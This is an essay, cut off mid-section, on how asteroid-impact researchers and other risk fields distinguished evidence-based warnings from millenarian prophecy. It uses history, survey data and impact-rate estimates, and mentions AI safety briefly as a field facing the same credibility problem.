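# How risk fields have separated credible concern from millenarian belief, and what this means for AI safety

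## What millenarian belief is, and how scientists mark themselves off from it

Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, usually through catastrophe and with salvation for some. The word goes back to the Book of Revelation, in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgement, but historians have found the same expectation in Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and secular movements. "Millennialism" means the same thing. "Apocalyptic belief" is a wider term for any conviction that the world as we know it will soon end, whether or not a better one follows.

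Scientists also warn of catastrophes, and since the mid-twentieth century these have included several that no human has ever witnessed, such as the impact of a very large asteroid or the loss of control over advanced AI. Some of these are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Because scientists cannot point to an earlier case, their warnings can sound much like prophecy to outsiders. Officials and journal editors have often responded with ridicule (the "giggle factor"), while people who already believed in the end of the world have sometimes embraced the warnings. Researchers on asteroids, nanotechnology, pandemics and climate have all had to distinguish themselves from these believers. AI safety, the research and policy field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, now has the same problem. Whether a field deserves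 to be considered separate from millenarian belief depends on what that belief is, and scholars of religion do not fully agree on a definition.

### Definitions and forms

The modern study of millenarian belief starts with the historian Norman Cohn, whose *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) dealt with revolutionary sects in medieval and Reformation Europe. Cohn called movements millenarian if they expect a salvation with five properties, which Wessinger (2024) quotes in full in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* This salvation is collective, enjoyed by the faithful as a group; terrestrial, happening on this earth and not in heaven; imminent, coming both soon and suddenly; total, bringing perfection rather than just improvement; and brought about by supernatural agencies. The sociologist Yonina Talmon condensed this definition to religious movements that expect "imminent, total, ultimate,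 this-worldly, collective salvation", which *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, quotes alongside Cohn's list.

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions who came to the subject through modern India rather than the Bible, found Cohn's list too narrow. Some groups expect salvation in heaven, others in a mixture of heaven and earth, and the change they await is not always total. Her definition still requires salvation to be imminent and collective, but the agent need only be divine or "superhuman", working alone or with human help. This includes groups that await rescue by extraterrestrials. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry by a research centre that studies such movements, also includes political movements, especially those that borrow religious themes without acknowledging it. Its examples include strands of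 Marxism, and Nazism with its thousand-year Reich.

Richard Landes, a medieval historian, applies the term still more broadly. In the preface to Searle and Newport's *Beyond the End* (2012), he defines millennialism as belief in the coming transformation of an evil world into a just and joyful one, and he finds it in democratic revolutions and in modernity itself. He concedes that a scholar who sees millennialism everywhere may not be identifying anything meaningful, but replies, "But what if it is?" Unlike Wessinger, he also separates the dream of a perfect world from the sense that it is about to arrive, and calls only the second "apocalyptic". This distinction is more useful here. Kant could write that philosophy has a millennium of its own because he placed it many generations away, and people did not abandon their work to wait for it.

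Scholars of Christianity used to sort these beliefs by whether Christ returns before or after the thousand years. In *Millennialism With and Without Mayhem* (1997), Wessinger proposed replacing those categories with two that also work outside Christianity. Catastrophic millennialists believe that humanity is in decline and that a superhuman agent will destroy the present order before building a new one. The Branch Davidians, a Bible-centred community near Waco, Texas, are an example. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that he and many of his followers would die, rise again, carry out God's judgement and set up a kingdom in the Holy Land. In April 1993, 76 Branch Davidians died in a fire at the end of a siege by federal agents. Progressive millennialists believe that people can build the perfect world by working to a divine or superhuman plan. Annie Besant, a British social reformer who became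 president of the Theosophical Society, spent decades working on education and Indian self-government with that aim. From 1908 she also lectured on the coming of a "World Teacher", whom she and a colleague soon identified as an Indian boy, Jiddu Krishnamurti. In 1929 he dissolved the organisation that had formed around him, but Besant continued to believe in him until she died.

"Progressive" here does not imply gentleness. Wessinger had expected it to, until contributors to a volume she edited classed the Khmer Rouge and Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, as progressive millennial movements. She also reports a variant called "avertive apocalypticism", in which believers think catastrophe is close but that the right action can prevent it. For some Catholic visionaries, that action was saying the rosary. This variant matters for comparing prophets with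 scientists, because scientists also warn that disaster is coming unless we act.

### Conspiracy and the end of the world

Believers in the end of the world very often believe in a conspiracy as well. The political scientist Michael Barkun explained why in *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003). He argued that conspiracy theorists assume nothing happens by accident, nothing is as it seems and everything is connected. Like millenarians, they see the world as a struggle between good and evil. A conspiracy theory identifies the evil and where it hides, and end-time belief adds an account of how it will be defeated. People can hold either belief without the other, but holding one makes the other easier to accept.

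Barkun added two ideas that matter for scientists. The first is "stigmatized knowledge", meaning claims that universities, medical bodies and other recognised authorities reject or ignore. Believers count the rejection as evidence for the claim, because they think the authorities are part of the plot. The second is "improvisational millennialism". Older movements mostly worked within a single tradition, as when a Protestant sect argued from scripture. Newer believers combine material from many sources, such as Revelation, flying saucers, fringe archaeology and real astronomy, into their own account of the end of the world. A sound scientific warning can therefore become part of a prophecy, and a scientist who then issues a denial may only strengthen believers' suspicion of a cover-up.

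Apocalyptic belief combined with a conspiracy theory can lead people to kill. Wessinger describes the Nazi leadership's belief in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. Those who believed in the plot also believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans destroyed them first. She classes this as avertive apocalypticism, with a conspiracy theory supplying the threat.

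### Six marks

Six features of millenarian movements recur in this literature. A movement need not have all of them (Wessinger notes that many have no messiah), and it can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Mark | What it consists of | Content or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence and date-setting | The end is near, sometimes on a named day | Content |
| Total transformation | The whole order of the world changes, for ruin or perfection | Content |
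| A saved group | The faithful come through, or inherit what follows | Content |
| Charismatic authority | People accept the claim because of who makes it | Conduct |
| Protection from disconfirmation | Followers explain away failed predictions and contrary evidence | Conduct |
| Fatalism or extreme remedies | Followers give up ordinary action, or think anything permissible | Conduct |

Content is what people claim about the world. Conduct is how they come to hold the claim, how they act on it, and what they do when it fails, which is often to reinterpret it. The two are not perfectly separate. For example, a predicted date is part of the claim, but quietly changing it afterwards is conduct.

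People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and their failures are a reason to doubt a new warning, but not to dismiss it on its content alone. Landes remarks that every prophet his field has studied "has been or is going to be" wrong. But that record depends largely on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares a new claim. Historians of millenarianism collect predictions that failed, while warnings that came true, or that prompted people to remove the danger, are recorded elsewhere. For extinction in particular, the record would look the same however high the risk had been, because nobody can ever find their own species' extinction in the past. The failures do discredit the prophets' methods, such as working out a timetable from Revelation.

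A little probability theory shows where the two kinds of mark belong. Let D be the proposition that the danger is real, and W the event that some group sounds the alarm. Then

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before it × P(W given D) / P(W given not-D).

The content of a warning affects the prior odds that it is true. Sudden transformations of everything are rare, so the prior odds of one should be low. A promise that only believers will survive should lower them further, since physical hazards affect people regardless of creed. The conduct of the group giving the warning affects the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the group is to raise the alarm when the danger is real than when it is not. If its members would raise the alarm whatever the evidence, the ratio is 1 and their warning leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the prior probability is one in a thousand. A warning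 from a group with a ratio of 50 raises it to nearly 5%, while a warning from a group with a ratio of 1 leaves it at one in a thousand. Even the worst conduct makes a warning worthless as evidence without making it false. For example, an earthquake on a real fault line is no less likely because a cult has predicted it.

How people act on a belief is also a clue to what kind of belief it is. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven around the world said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ran out. Few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they didn't expect to repay. The piece argues that climate scientists who predict catastrophe behave quite differently, starting with the care they take over evidence. The comparison is fair to people who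 only half believe a prediction, but acting on a belief doesn't show that the belief is sensible. Landes lists believers who stopped planting their crops, from Christians around the year 200 to followers of the American preacher William Miller in 1843–44. The scientists differ from the Millerites in their care over evidence, not in their willingness to act.

### Hughes: bias in both directions

The sociologist James Hughes applied the history of millenarianism to the study of catastrophic risk in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued against dismissing all discussion of such risks as hysteria. Hughes thinks the millennial impulse is ancient, found in every culture and probably unavoidable when people consider very large dangers. He recommends learning its typical errors and checking one's own thinking for them.

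Hughes names four errors. The first two are a utopian optimism that he calls manic and an apocalyptic pessimism that he calls depressive. The third is fatalism, the belief that human action cannot alter the outcome, and the fourth is messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in securing it. The same habit of mind can therefore lead someone to overestimate a danger or to underestimate it. Hughes argues that all four errors lead people to undervalue ordinary politics. The optimist sees no need for regulation, the fatalist sees no use in it, and the messianist wants approval for the mission more than votes for a policy. Impatience with slow politics can also lead people to favor authoritarian leaders and violence.

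Hughes's best example of distortion is American spending on biological threats after September 2001. He argues that apocalyptic fear of bioterrorism, aided by political and industrial interests, drew attention away from natural epidemics such as pandemic influenza, which were more likely and deadlier. He then partly retracts this, wondering whether governments had too little apocalyptic anxiety about plagues. His example of a good outcome is the Year 2000 problem. Older software stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that it would fail when 2000 arrived. Some Christians saw a portent, and survivalists bought generators and guns. Meanwhile, governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many analysts concluded that the repairs had averted serious failures, though Hughes grants that people still dispute whether the spending was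 necessary.

That dispute shows a weakness in the case. When people prevent a disaster, they also remove the evidence that it was coming, so Hughes cannot tell how much of the money was spent on a real fault and how much on anxiety. He offers no measurements of bias in the chapter. He does establish that someone can have a millennial bias about a real danger, a more modest claim that I think most readers would accept. He calls fear of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "entirely warranted", and fatalism would be accurate about some events, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst, because humanity really would be helpless against them. He acknowledges that people may accept his four types and still disagree about whether a particular forecast is an instance of one. Settling that requires looking at the evidence for the forecast, which his chapter expressly leaves to others.

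### How common the belief is

Millenarian belief extends beyond small sects. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026) reports surveys of some 3,500 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants. For the main study, they registered their analysis plan in advance and gave the questionnaire to 1,409 Americans: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime.

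That figure covers apocalyptic belief in the broad sense, and only some of those who hold it are millenarians. Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people mean very different things by the end of the world, including human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, and the physical destruction of the planet. On a narrower question, Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults think Jesus will definitely or probably return while they are alive.

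Earlier studies had mostly asked just how near people thought the end was. The new questionnaire has five dimensions, which UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* sets out:

- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come
- anthropogenic causality, or whether humans will cause it
- theogenic causality, or whether God or other supernatural forces will
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it
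- emotional valence, or whether the end will be a good thing or a bad one

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and asked how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate and which remedies they would support. The remedies included spending a tenth of national output, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

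People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action, while people who thought the end was in divine hands supported less extreme action. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that believing the end was near predicted both perceived severity and support for drastic measures, but for belief in a human cause it reports only higher perceived severity. Religious and non-religious participants agreed that humans play a part in the fate of the species, so most people do not treat human and divine causes as mutually exclusive.

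The result suggests that believers still care about the future. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet as saying "They care deeply". In terms of the six marks, fatalism went with belief in a divine cause, and support for extreme remedies went with belief that the end is near. No theory yet explains why people who thought the end would be a good thing also supported extreme action against the risks. This link held after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. These findings all come from a survey at a single point in time, so they cannot show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. StudyFinds reports that the beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is a lot for a psychological scale, but other things account for most of the variation.

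This is awkward for scientists, because "the end may be near, and we are causing it" is roughly what a climate researcher or a nuclear physicist may want the public to understand. It is also the combination of beliefs that was associated with support for drastic measures. The questionnaire records what respondents believe, not how they came to believe it, so someone who had read the technical literature and someone who had watched videos about secret bunkers could give the same answers.

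### Boundary work

Scientists therefore have to show the difference in some other way, an effort sociologists call "boundary work". Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in a 1983 article in the *American Sociological Review*. Philosophers such as Karl Popper had looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Popper's was that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, so that a test could refute it. Gieryn instead used three cases to examine what scientists say when they need to draw the line in public, and what they gain by drawing it.

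John Tyndall, the physicist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, wanted money and a place in education for Victorian science, and competed for them with the clergy and with engineers and mechanics. He described science as useful, empirical and free of dogma when he argued against the clergy. Engineers and mechanics could fairly claim to have built the railways without help from scientists, so when he argued against them he described science as theoretical, disinterested and valuable even when it had no use. Gieryn argued that Tyndall gave science whatever qualities the rival he was facing lacked. Both descriptions were partly true, but they are hard to reconcile.

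In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and their critics disputed who counted as a scientist. George Combe and other phrenologists held that the brain has separate organs for separate faculties, and that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. Combe insisted that this was a science based on observation. Anatomists and philosophers at the university replied that phrenologists ignored contrary evidence and sought approval from popular audiences. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused them a section, and in 1836 Combe competed for the university's chair of logic and lost to his leading critic, William Hamilton. The anatomists had good arguments, but they also had posts and reputations to protect, and they wanted to avoid the quarrel with the churches that Combe's doctrines were likely to start.

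Gieryn's last case dates from 1982, a year before his paper. Officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military advantage from open American research, and proposed controls on publication. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by separating basic science from the technology that others make out of it. The panel argued that the leaks that mattered came mostly from the technology, so universities should stay open. Scientists drew this boundary to keep their autonomy, and it also placed responsibility for the dangerous uses of knowledge outside science.

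Gieryn concluded that the boundary of science is flexible, sometimes inconsistent, and drawn where it serves a purpose, though he did not conclude that phrenology was as good as anatomy. His cases are a reason to be wary when someone calls an opponent "millenarian", because the label is itself a way to draw such boundaries. People stop listening to a field that is unfairly given the label, whatever its evidence. CenSAMM notes that liberal politicians and writers have used it to discredit rivals on both the left and the right, and Landes thinks most cultures use ridicule to defend themselves against apocalyptic movements.

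The reply "we are scientists" is no better as evidence. Landes recounts that when Marx's opponents called him a millenarian enthusiast, he answered that his theory of history was scientific. Combe said the same of phrenology. Tyndall, at least once, went further and supported a test that could have gone against him. In 1872 he backed a proposal that Christians pray for the patients of a single hospital ward over several years, so that anyone could compare its death rate with that of other wards. The proposal offended the clergy, and nobody ran the experiment.

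## Measuring the danger: how asteroid impact became a serious subject

In the 1980s a small group of astronomers began to warn that an asteroid could end civilisation. Many people had already heard something similar from Immanuel Velikovsky, a Russian-born psychoanalyst whose *Worlds in Collision* (1950) was a bestseller. Velikovsky read ancient myths and the Book of Exodus as eyewitness reports of events in the sky. He concluded that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, which passed close to Earth around 1500 BC and brought the plagues of Egypt before settling into its present orbit. Astronomers replied that this was physically impossible. Some threatened to boycott his publisher, Macmillan, which sold textbooks to universities, and Macmillan passed the book to a rival. Velikovsky's admirers could then say the establishment had tried to silence him, which made his theory a typical case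 of Barkun's "stigmatized knowledge". Any astronomer who claimed that something from the sky had changed history risked sounding like him.

The British astronomers Victor Clube and Bill Napier were harder to disown, because they were professionals and much of their astronomy was orthodox. In *The Cosmic Serpent* (1982) and later books, they proposed that a giant comet had broken up in the inner solar system within the last few tens of thousands of years. They argued that Earth occasionally runs into dense parts of the debris, and that people recorded the results in myth and religion. Clark Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, noted that this "neo-catastrophist" view was popular in Britain and that it implies a much greater danger to Earth than most scientists accept.

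The two sides disagree mainly about timing. If impacts come in storms, a rate averaged over billions of years is a poor guide to the next thousand. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, acknowledged that storms were possible but treated impacts as random in time. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2002), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, found no reliable evidence of short spikes, and said that spikes could have added only modestly to the total. That leaves the storm theory unsupported, though a brief storm could be severe without raising a long-term average much. Napier has not softened his tone. In BBC Science Focus' *The sky is falling*, he said that a comet that went by in 1983 "would have sterilised the planet" if it had hit Earth. The comet passed 4.7 million kilometres away, about twelve times the distance to the Moon.

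A related theory, the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis, holds that a swarm of comet fragments caused a catastrophe 12,900 years ago. *Preventing and correcting spread of misinformation about near-Earth objects* (Boslough, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that its supporters have accused mainstream scientists of forming a cabal to suppress the evidence, and that journals have retracted some of the papers in its favour. Boslough has long opposed the hypothesis, so this account is not neutral, but the retractions are on record. The article also says that misinformation about near-Earth objects has killed far more people than the objects have. It recalls the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group who killed themselves in 1997, after a radio host spread a rumour that an alien spacecraft was travelling with Comet Hale-Bopp.

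### The giggle factor

Astronomers met ridicule even when nobody disputed their physics. National Geographic recounts that before the asteroid Icarus flew past in 1968, nervous people telephoned newspapers and astronomers assured the public that it would miss. Paul Sandorff, who taught engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked a class to work out how to stop it as an exercise, and some students remembered jokes about the course. The class published a plan, which had no effect on policy. *Planetary defence* quotes the international lawyer James Green, who thinks that "asteroid paranoia" in the press still makes it easy to leave the subject to "science fiction fans and conspiracy theorists".

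Chapman took part in most of what followed, and his history is the fullest account of it. In spring 1988 he and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, submitted an abstract on the present-day hazard to a conference on mass extinctions at Snowbird, Utah. The organisers rejected it, partly because they worried that talk of a modern danger would distort the rational discussion they hoped to have about the death of the dinosaurs. Many of the people at Snowbird had only recently persuaded colleagues to take ancient impacts seriously, so the rejection looks like Gieryn's boundary work, an attempt to keep an unfamiliar idea away from one that had just become respectable. Chapman and Morrison appealed, and the organisers allowed them a poster but not a talk.

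The two men later wrote a technical article on the hazard and sent it to *Science*, which rejected it without review. *Nature* published it in early 1994. Chapman says the editors of *Science* never gave a satisfactory explanation. He may be right to suspect prejudice, but *Science* rejects many papers at that stage. NASA's 1981 workshop on the hazard, at Snowmass, Colorado, also led to suspicion, because its report never came out and some people assumed that NASA had suppressed it. Chapman interviewed those responsible and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

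NASA was reluctant to take on the asteroid hazard in the 1990s. After Congress asked the agency for studies of detection and defence, it printed very few copies of the reports, sent brief, watered-down versions to Congress in 1993 and issued no press releases. A reported $1.5 million for searches shrank to less than $500,000. Chapman blames the reluctance partly on the giggle factor. Columnists had already mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids in a speech. But Chapman also reports an objection that didn't depend on ridicule. Wesley Huntress, the official in charge of space science, thought the hazard competed for money with the basic research he favoured.

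### From craters to an impact rate

The astronomers' best answer to ridicule was a number that other people could check. They had two ways to get it.

Craters on the Moon last because there is no weather to wear them away. Researchers count the craters of each size on a lunar plain and divide by the plain's area and its age, which they know from radioactive dating of rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back. They use the physics of impacts to work out how large an object makes a crater of a given size. Then they adjust for Earth, which is a bigger target with stronger gravity. This gives the average rate at which objects of each size have hit Earth over about three billion years.

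Telescopes show what is out there now. An asteroid appears as a point of light that moves against the stars, and astronomers can calculate a preliminary orbit from a single night's observations. No survey sees every asteroid, so they estimate the missing ones rather as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake, by checking how much of a new catch already carries a tag:

total = number already known × (all detections ÷ detections of known objects).

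Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist by checking how many of those found in a new sweep were already known. If they know of 500, and a sweep picks up 100, including 60 they already knew about, the total is about 830. One group used this method to estimate that there were 855 near-Earth asteroids larger than roughly a kilometre. That is probably too low, because asteroids that are easy to see are found repeatedly. Others simulated what fraction of an assumed population their telescopes should have detected, and their estimates ranged from 689 to 1,227. Morrison, Harris and colleagues judged that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 1,200. The impact rate is the population multiplied by the average chance that one such asteroid hits Earth in a year, which astronomers calculate from the orbits.

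For objects more than 100 metres across, the telescope results agreed well with the lunar craters. This agreement is the strongest part of the case because the two could easily have differed, and neither result depends on the reputation of the person reporting it. Velikovsky had nothing comparable, since his readings of myths could be checked only against the myths themselves.

Estimates of the damage are much weaker. The main global danger is fine dust in the stratosphere, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Chapman and Morrison defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and placed the threshold at an asteroid about 1.5 to 2 kilometres across. The energy required is uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 4 kilometres. In 2002 another researcher questioned the calculation's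 assumptions about dust. The one-quarter figure is a definition, and nobody has measured how a modern society copes with a year without crops.

### Expected deaths

To compare this danger with familiar ones, Morrison, Chapman and the psychologist Paul Slovic multiplied its probability by its death toll. Take an impact with a chance of 1 in 500,000 each year that would kill a quarter of 6 billion people:

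1/500,000 × 1/4 × 6,000,000,000 = 3,000 expected deaths a year.

That is about one chance in two million a year for each person alive. At that rate, the risk from impacts was in the same range as the risk from other natural disasters, and for an average American it was somewhat higher than the risk from earthquakes, floods or severe storms.

The answer moves a great deal with the inputs. In one common model, doubling the diameter cuts the number of asteroids by a factor of about 5.7 (two to the power 2.5). Applying that to the range of possible thresholds, and keeping the death toll at 1.5 billion, gives these figures:

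| Assumption | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1 km | 1 in 90,000 | 17,000 |
| Threshold at 2 km | 1 in 500,000 | 3,000 |
| Threshold at 4 km | 1 in 2.8 million | 530 |
| Threshold at 2 km, after a survey has found and cleared 90% | 1 in 5 million | 300 |

Chapman's own history gives a figure of hundreds of deaths a year. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* (Chapman 2002) puts the chance of a 2-kilometre impact at one in a million a year, which would halve the estimate of 3,000 deaths a year. A figure that can vary thirtyfold is too imprecise for fine comparisons, but it is good enough to show that impacts belong on the same list of hazards as floods, though not at the top. Chapman thought that several other hazards, mostly medical, accidental or connected with war, deserved more urgent attention.

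A survey lowers the estimated risk in the last row of the table without moving any asteroids. Each large asteroid either will or won't hit Earth in the next century, and the 1 in 500,000 reflects our uncertainty about which. When astronomers find an asteroid and calculate that it will miss, they remove its share of the risk. If they found one that was going to hit, the estimate would jump, and people would have decades to deflect it. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison 2005) put the risk left after a 90% survey at roughly 100 deaths a year, which is lower than the table's 300 partly because surveys find the largest asteroids first. A later estimate by the astronomer Alan Harris, in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, was 91.

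Expected annual deaths are still an odd measure, because the actual number is zero in almost every year, and Morrison concedes that the average is "meaningless to most people". More generally, anyone can make a tiny probability look important by attaching a large enough death toll to it, and prophets of doom often predict large ones. The asteroid estimate can be defended against this objection because astronomers measured the probability without reference to the death toll.

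### A survey expected to find nothing

In 1992 a NASA committee under Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey. Its six telescopes would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than a kilometre, or about three-quarters of all dangerous objects, including comets. The committee expected none of them to be on course to hit Earth soon. If so, the remaining hazard would be a quarter of the original.

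It would be odd for a prophet to request such a survey. The committee gave no date for a disaster, only one by which the question would be mostly settled, and it expected the answer to be reassuring. Nobody had to change how they lived. The survey also raises the likelihood ratio of any later warning, because astronomers who have examined hundreds of asteroids and declared each of them safe have shown that they don't sound the alarm every time.

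The searchers also lowered their estimate of the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, from between 1,500 and 2,000 to about 1,000 by 2002. This made their target easier to reach and their subject slightly less alarming.

Sound numbers made an asteroid survey defensible, but getting it funded took years and required publicity. In 1995 a second committee, under Shoemaker, proposed a ten-year survey costing about $60 million. NASA sent the plan to Congress but, citing its budget, recommended against starting it. The agency committed itself to the 90% goal only in 1998, the year of a widely reported false alarm and two Hollywood films about impacts. A few years later it was spending about $3 million a year on the search.

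### One impact in the past and one on television

Until 1980, astronomers could calculate that large impacts must have happened, but they knew of none that had harmed life. That year, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy. The clay dates from the end of the dinosaurs, then dated to 65 million years ago. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had struck Earth, and that the dust it threw into the air had blocked sunlight and killed most species. Other researchers found the same iridium around the world, and in 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico.

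Morrison thought the most revolutionary part of the paper was how small the object was. It had about a billionth of Earth's mass and barely marked the planet geologically, yet it changed the course of evolution. A much smaller impact could therefore wreck agriculture. Sceptics could also attack the paper's claim of catastrophe with evidence, and for a decade many palaeontologists did.

Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in early 1993, when it was already in pieces and orbiting Jupiter. In July 1994 astronomers watched through telescopes as the fragments hit the planet one after another and left dark marks as large as Earth. Benford wrote soon afterwards in *The Big Wham* that the impacts "struck a clear, vibrant chord in the public". Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the impacts had ended.

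The comet should have changed few estimates of the danger to Earth, because astronomers already knew that Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often. It did allow researchers to test their computer models by comparing the fireballs and debris with simulated ones, since the impacts were comparable in energy to a 2-kilometre asteroid striking Earth. The comet affected officials and the public much more than it affected the evidence, because people who had found the idea of an impact funny had now seen one.

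NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre. Astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, and none posed a threat for the next few centuries. The catalogue of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes passed 40,000 in November 2025. Most of the remaining work concerns objects that could destroy a city or a region. Romana Kofler writes in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*, a chapter in a 2026 report on global risks, that vast numbers of these smaller asteroids are still unknown. Kofler works at the United Nations office that now passes astronomers' warnings to governments. The office sent its first formal warning in January 2025, about an asteroid roughly 60 metres across, and further observations soon ruled out an impact with Earth.

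### The weapons scientists

Some of the astronomers' allies were awkward in a different way from the neo-catastrophists. Congress had asked NASA to study how to stop an asteroid as well as how to find one, and in January 1992 NASA held a workshop on interception at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Edward Teller dominated the workshop. He was a principal inventor of the hydrogen bomb and a champion of the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), the American programme to shoot down missiles, which was losing its purpose because the Cold War had just ended.

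Morrison (2003) describes the meeting from the astronomers' side. The atmosphere destroys nearly all stony objects smaller than about 50 metres, but the opening paper, by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, claimed that any asteroid more than 4 metres across would get through and explode on the ground. Wood estimated that this happened about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. Some astronomers noticed that 4 metres was about the size of a ballistic missile. Morrison and Shoemaker explained the error in the first session, and nobody asked a question. Speaker after speaker then presented ways to shoot down 4-metre asteroids at the last moment. Teller suggested that it might be appropriate to develop a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

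Wood's figure was also an expected number of deaths, and it was close to some of the astronomers' estimates. But it implied deaths every year, and anyone could see that these were not happening. The astronomers expected most deaths to come from an event so rare that a lack of recorded deaths proves nothing either way. Their estimate was therefore harder to refute than Wood's, and its credibility depended entirely on the craters and telescope counts behind it.

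The organisers had kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Commentators accused the weapons laboratories of inventing an enemy to replace the Soviet Union, and some suspected the astronomers of wanting money for telescopes. Chapman had his name removed from the workshop report, and he thinks the affair was one reason NASA kept its distance from the subject.

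Evidence persuaded Teller within months that small asteroids were harmless, and by January 1993 he apparently accepted a survey with ground-based telescopes. But he still wanted nuclear tests, and at a conference in Erice, Sicily, that spring he insisted that people should practise on real asteroids, partly because agreement to use nuclear explosives in space would take years to negotiate. Nearly everyone else opposed this, including Shoemaker and the Spaceguard astronomers. The participants settled on a sentence in which "many of us" believed that building and testing could wait. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster, also objected that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from Earth could steer one towards it. Since impacts are so rare, he considered misuse the greater danger.

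In *Colliding Worlds*, Felicity Mellor (2007), who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argues that the astronomers were themselves responsible for their association with the Star Wars scientists. They kept meeting these scientists despite their worries about weapons in space, and Mellor attributes this to the story they told about asteroids. Astronomers had once treated asteroids as minor parts of an orderly solar system. To present them as a threat, they drew on the plot of science fiction, in which a deadly object approaches and technology saves the world. That plot called for someone to stop the object, and the people who offered to do so built bombs. Mellor calls this pull a "narrative imperative" and thinks it helped to make war in space look legitimate.

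There is evidence for Mellor's reading. The survey took its name from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The scientists at Snowmass had discussed nuclear interception in 1981, two years before the Star Wars programme began. Morrison himself writes that surveys are worthwhile because people could, at least in principle, deflect what they find. The resemblance to millenarian belief is closer here than anywhere else in the field, since Mellor is describing a story of collective rescue from the sky.

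The astronomers can reply that Congress had ordered both studies, that they were invited to Los Alamos at the last minute, and that they opposed the weapons scientists there. They wanted to search for asteroids first, which requires no weapons. A pair of Air Force telescopes made most of the discoveries around 2000, but the astronomers' wish for good telescopes explains that without any influence from fiction. Mellor's argument accounts better for how astronomers presented the hazard than for what they asked governments to do about it. Deflecting an asteroid didn't have to be a military task either. In its first deflection test, in 2022, NASA crashed an unarmed spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

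## Announcing a threat that may vanish: the asteroid warning scale

Astronomers sometimes find an asteroid that they cannot immediately rule out as a danger. For days or months they may have to tell people that it could hit Earth on a particular date, knowing that they will probably withdraw the warning later. To outsiders, this can look like date-setting followed by a failed prophecy. Astronomers learned how to handle these warnings partly from their own mistakes.

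### The scare of March 1998

Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). In 1992 he told a *Boston Globe* reporter that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth early in the twenty-second century. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Don Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) showed that Earth was safe, and *Newsweek* covered the argument between the two men under the title "Doomsday Science".

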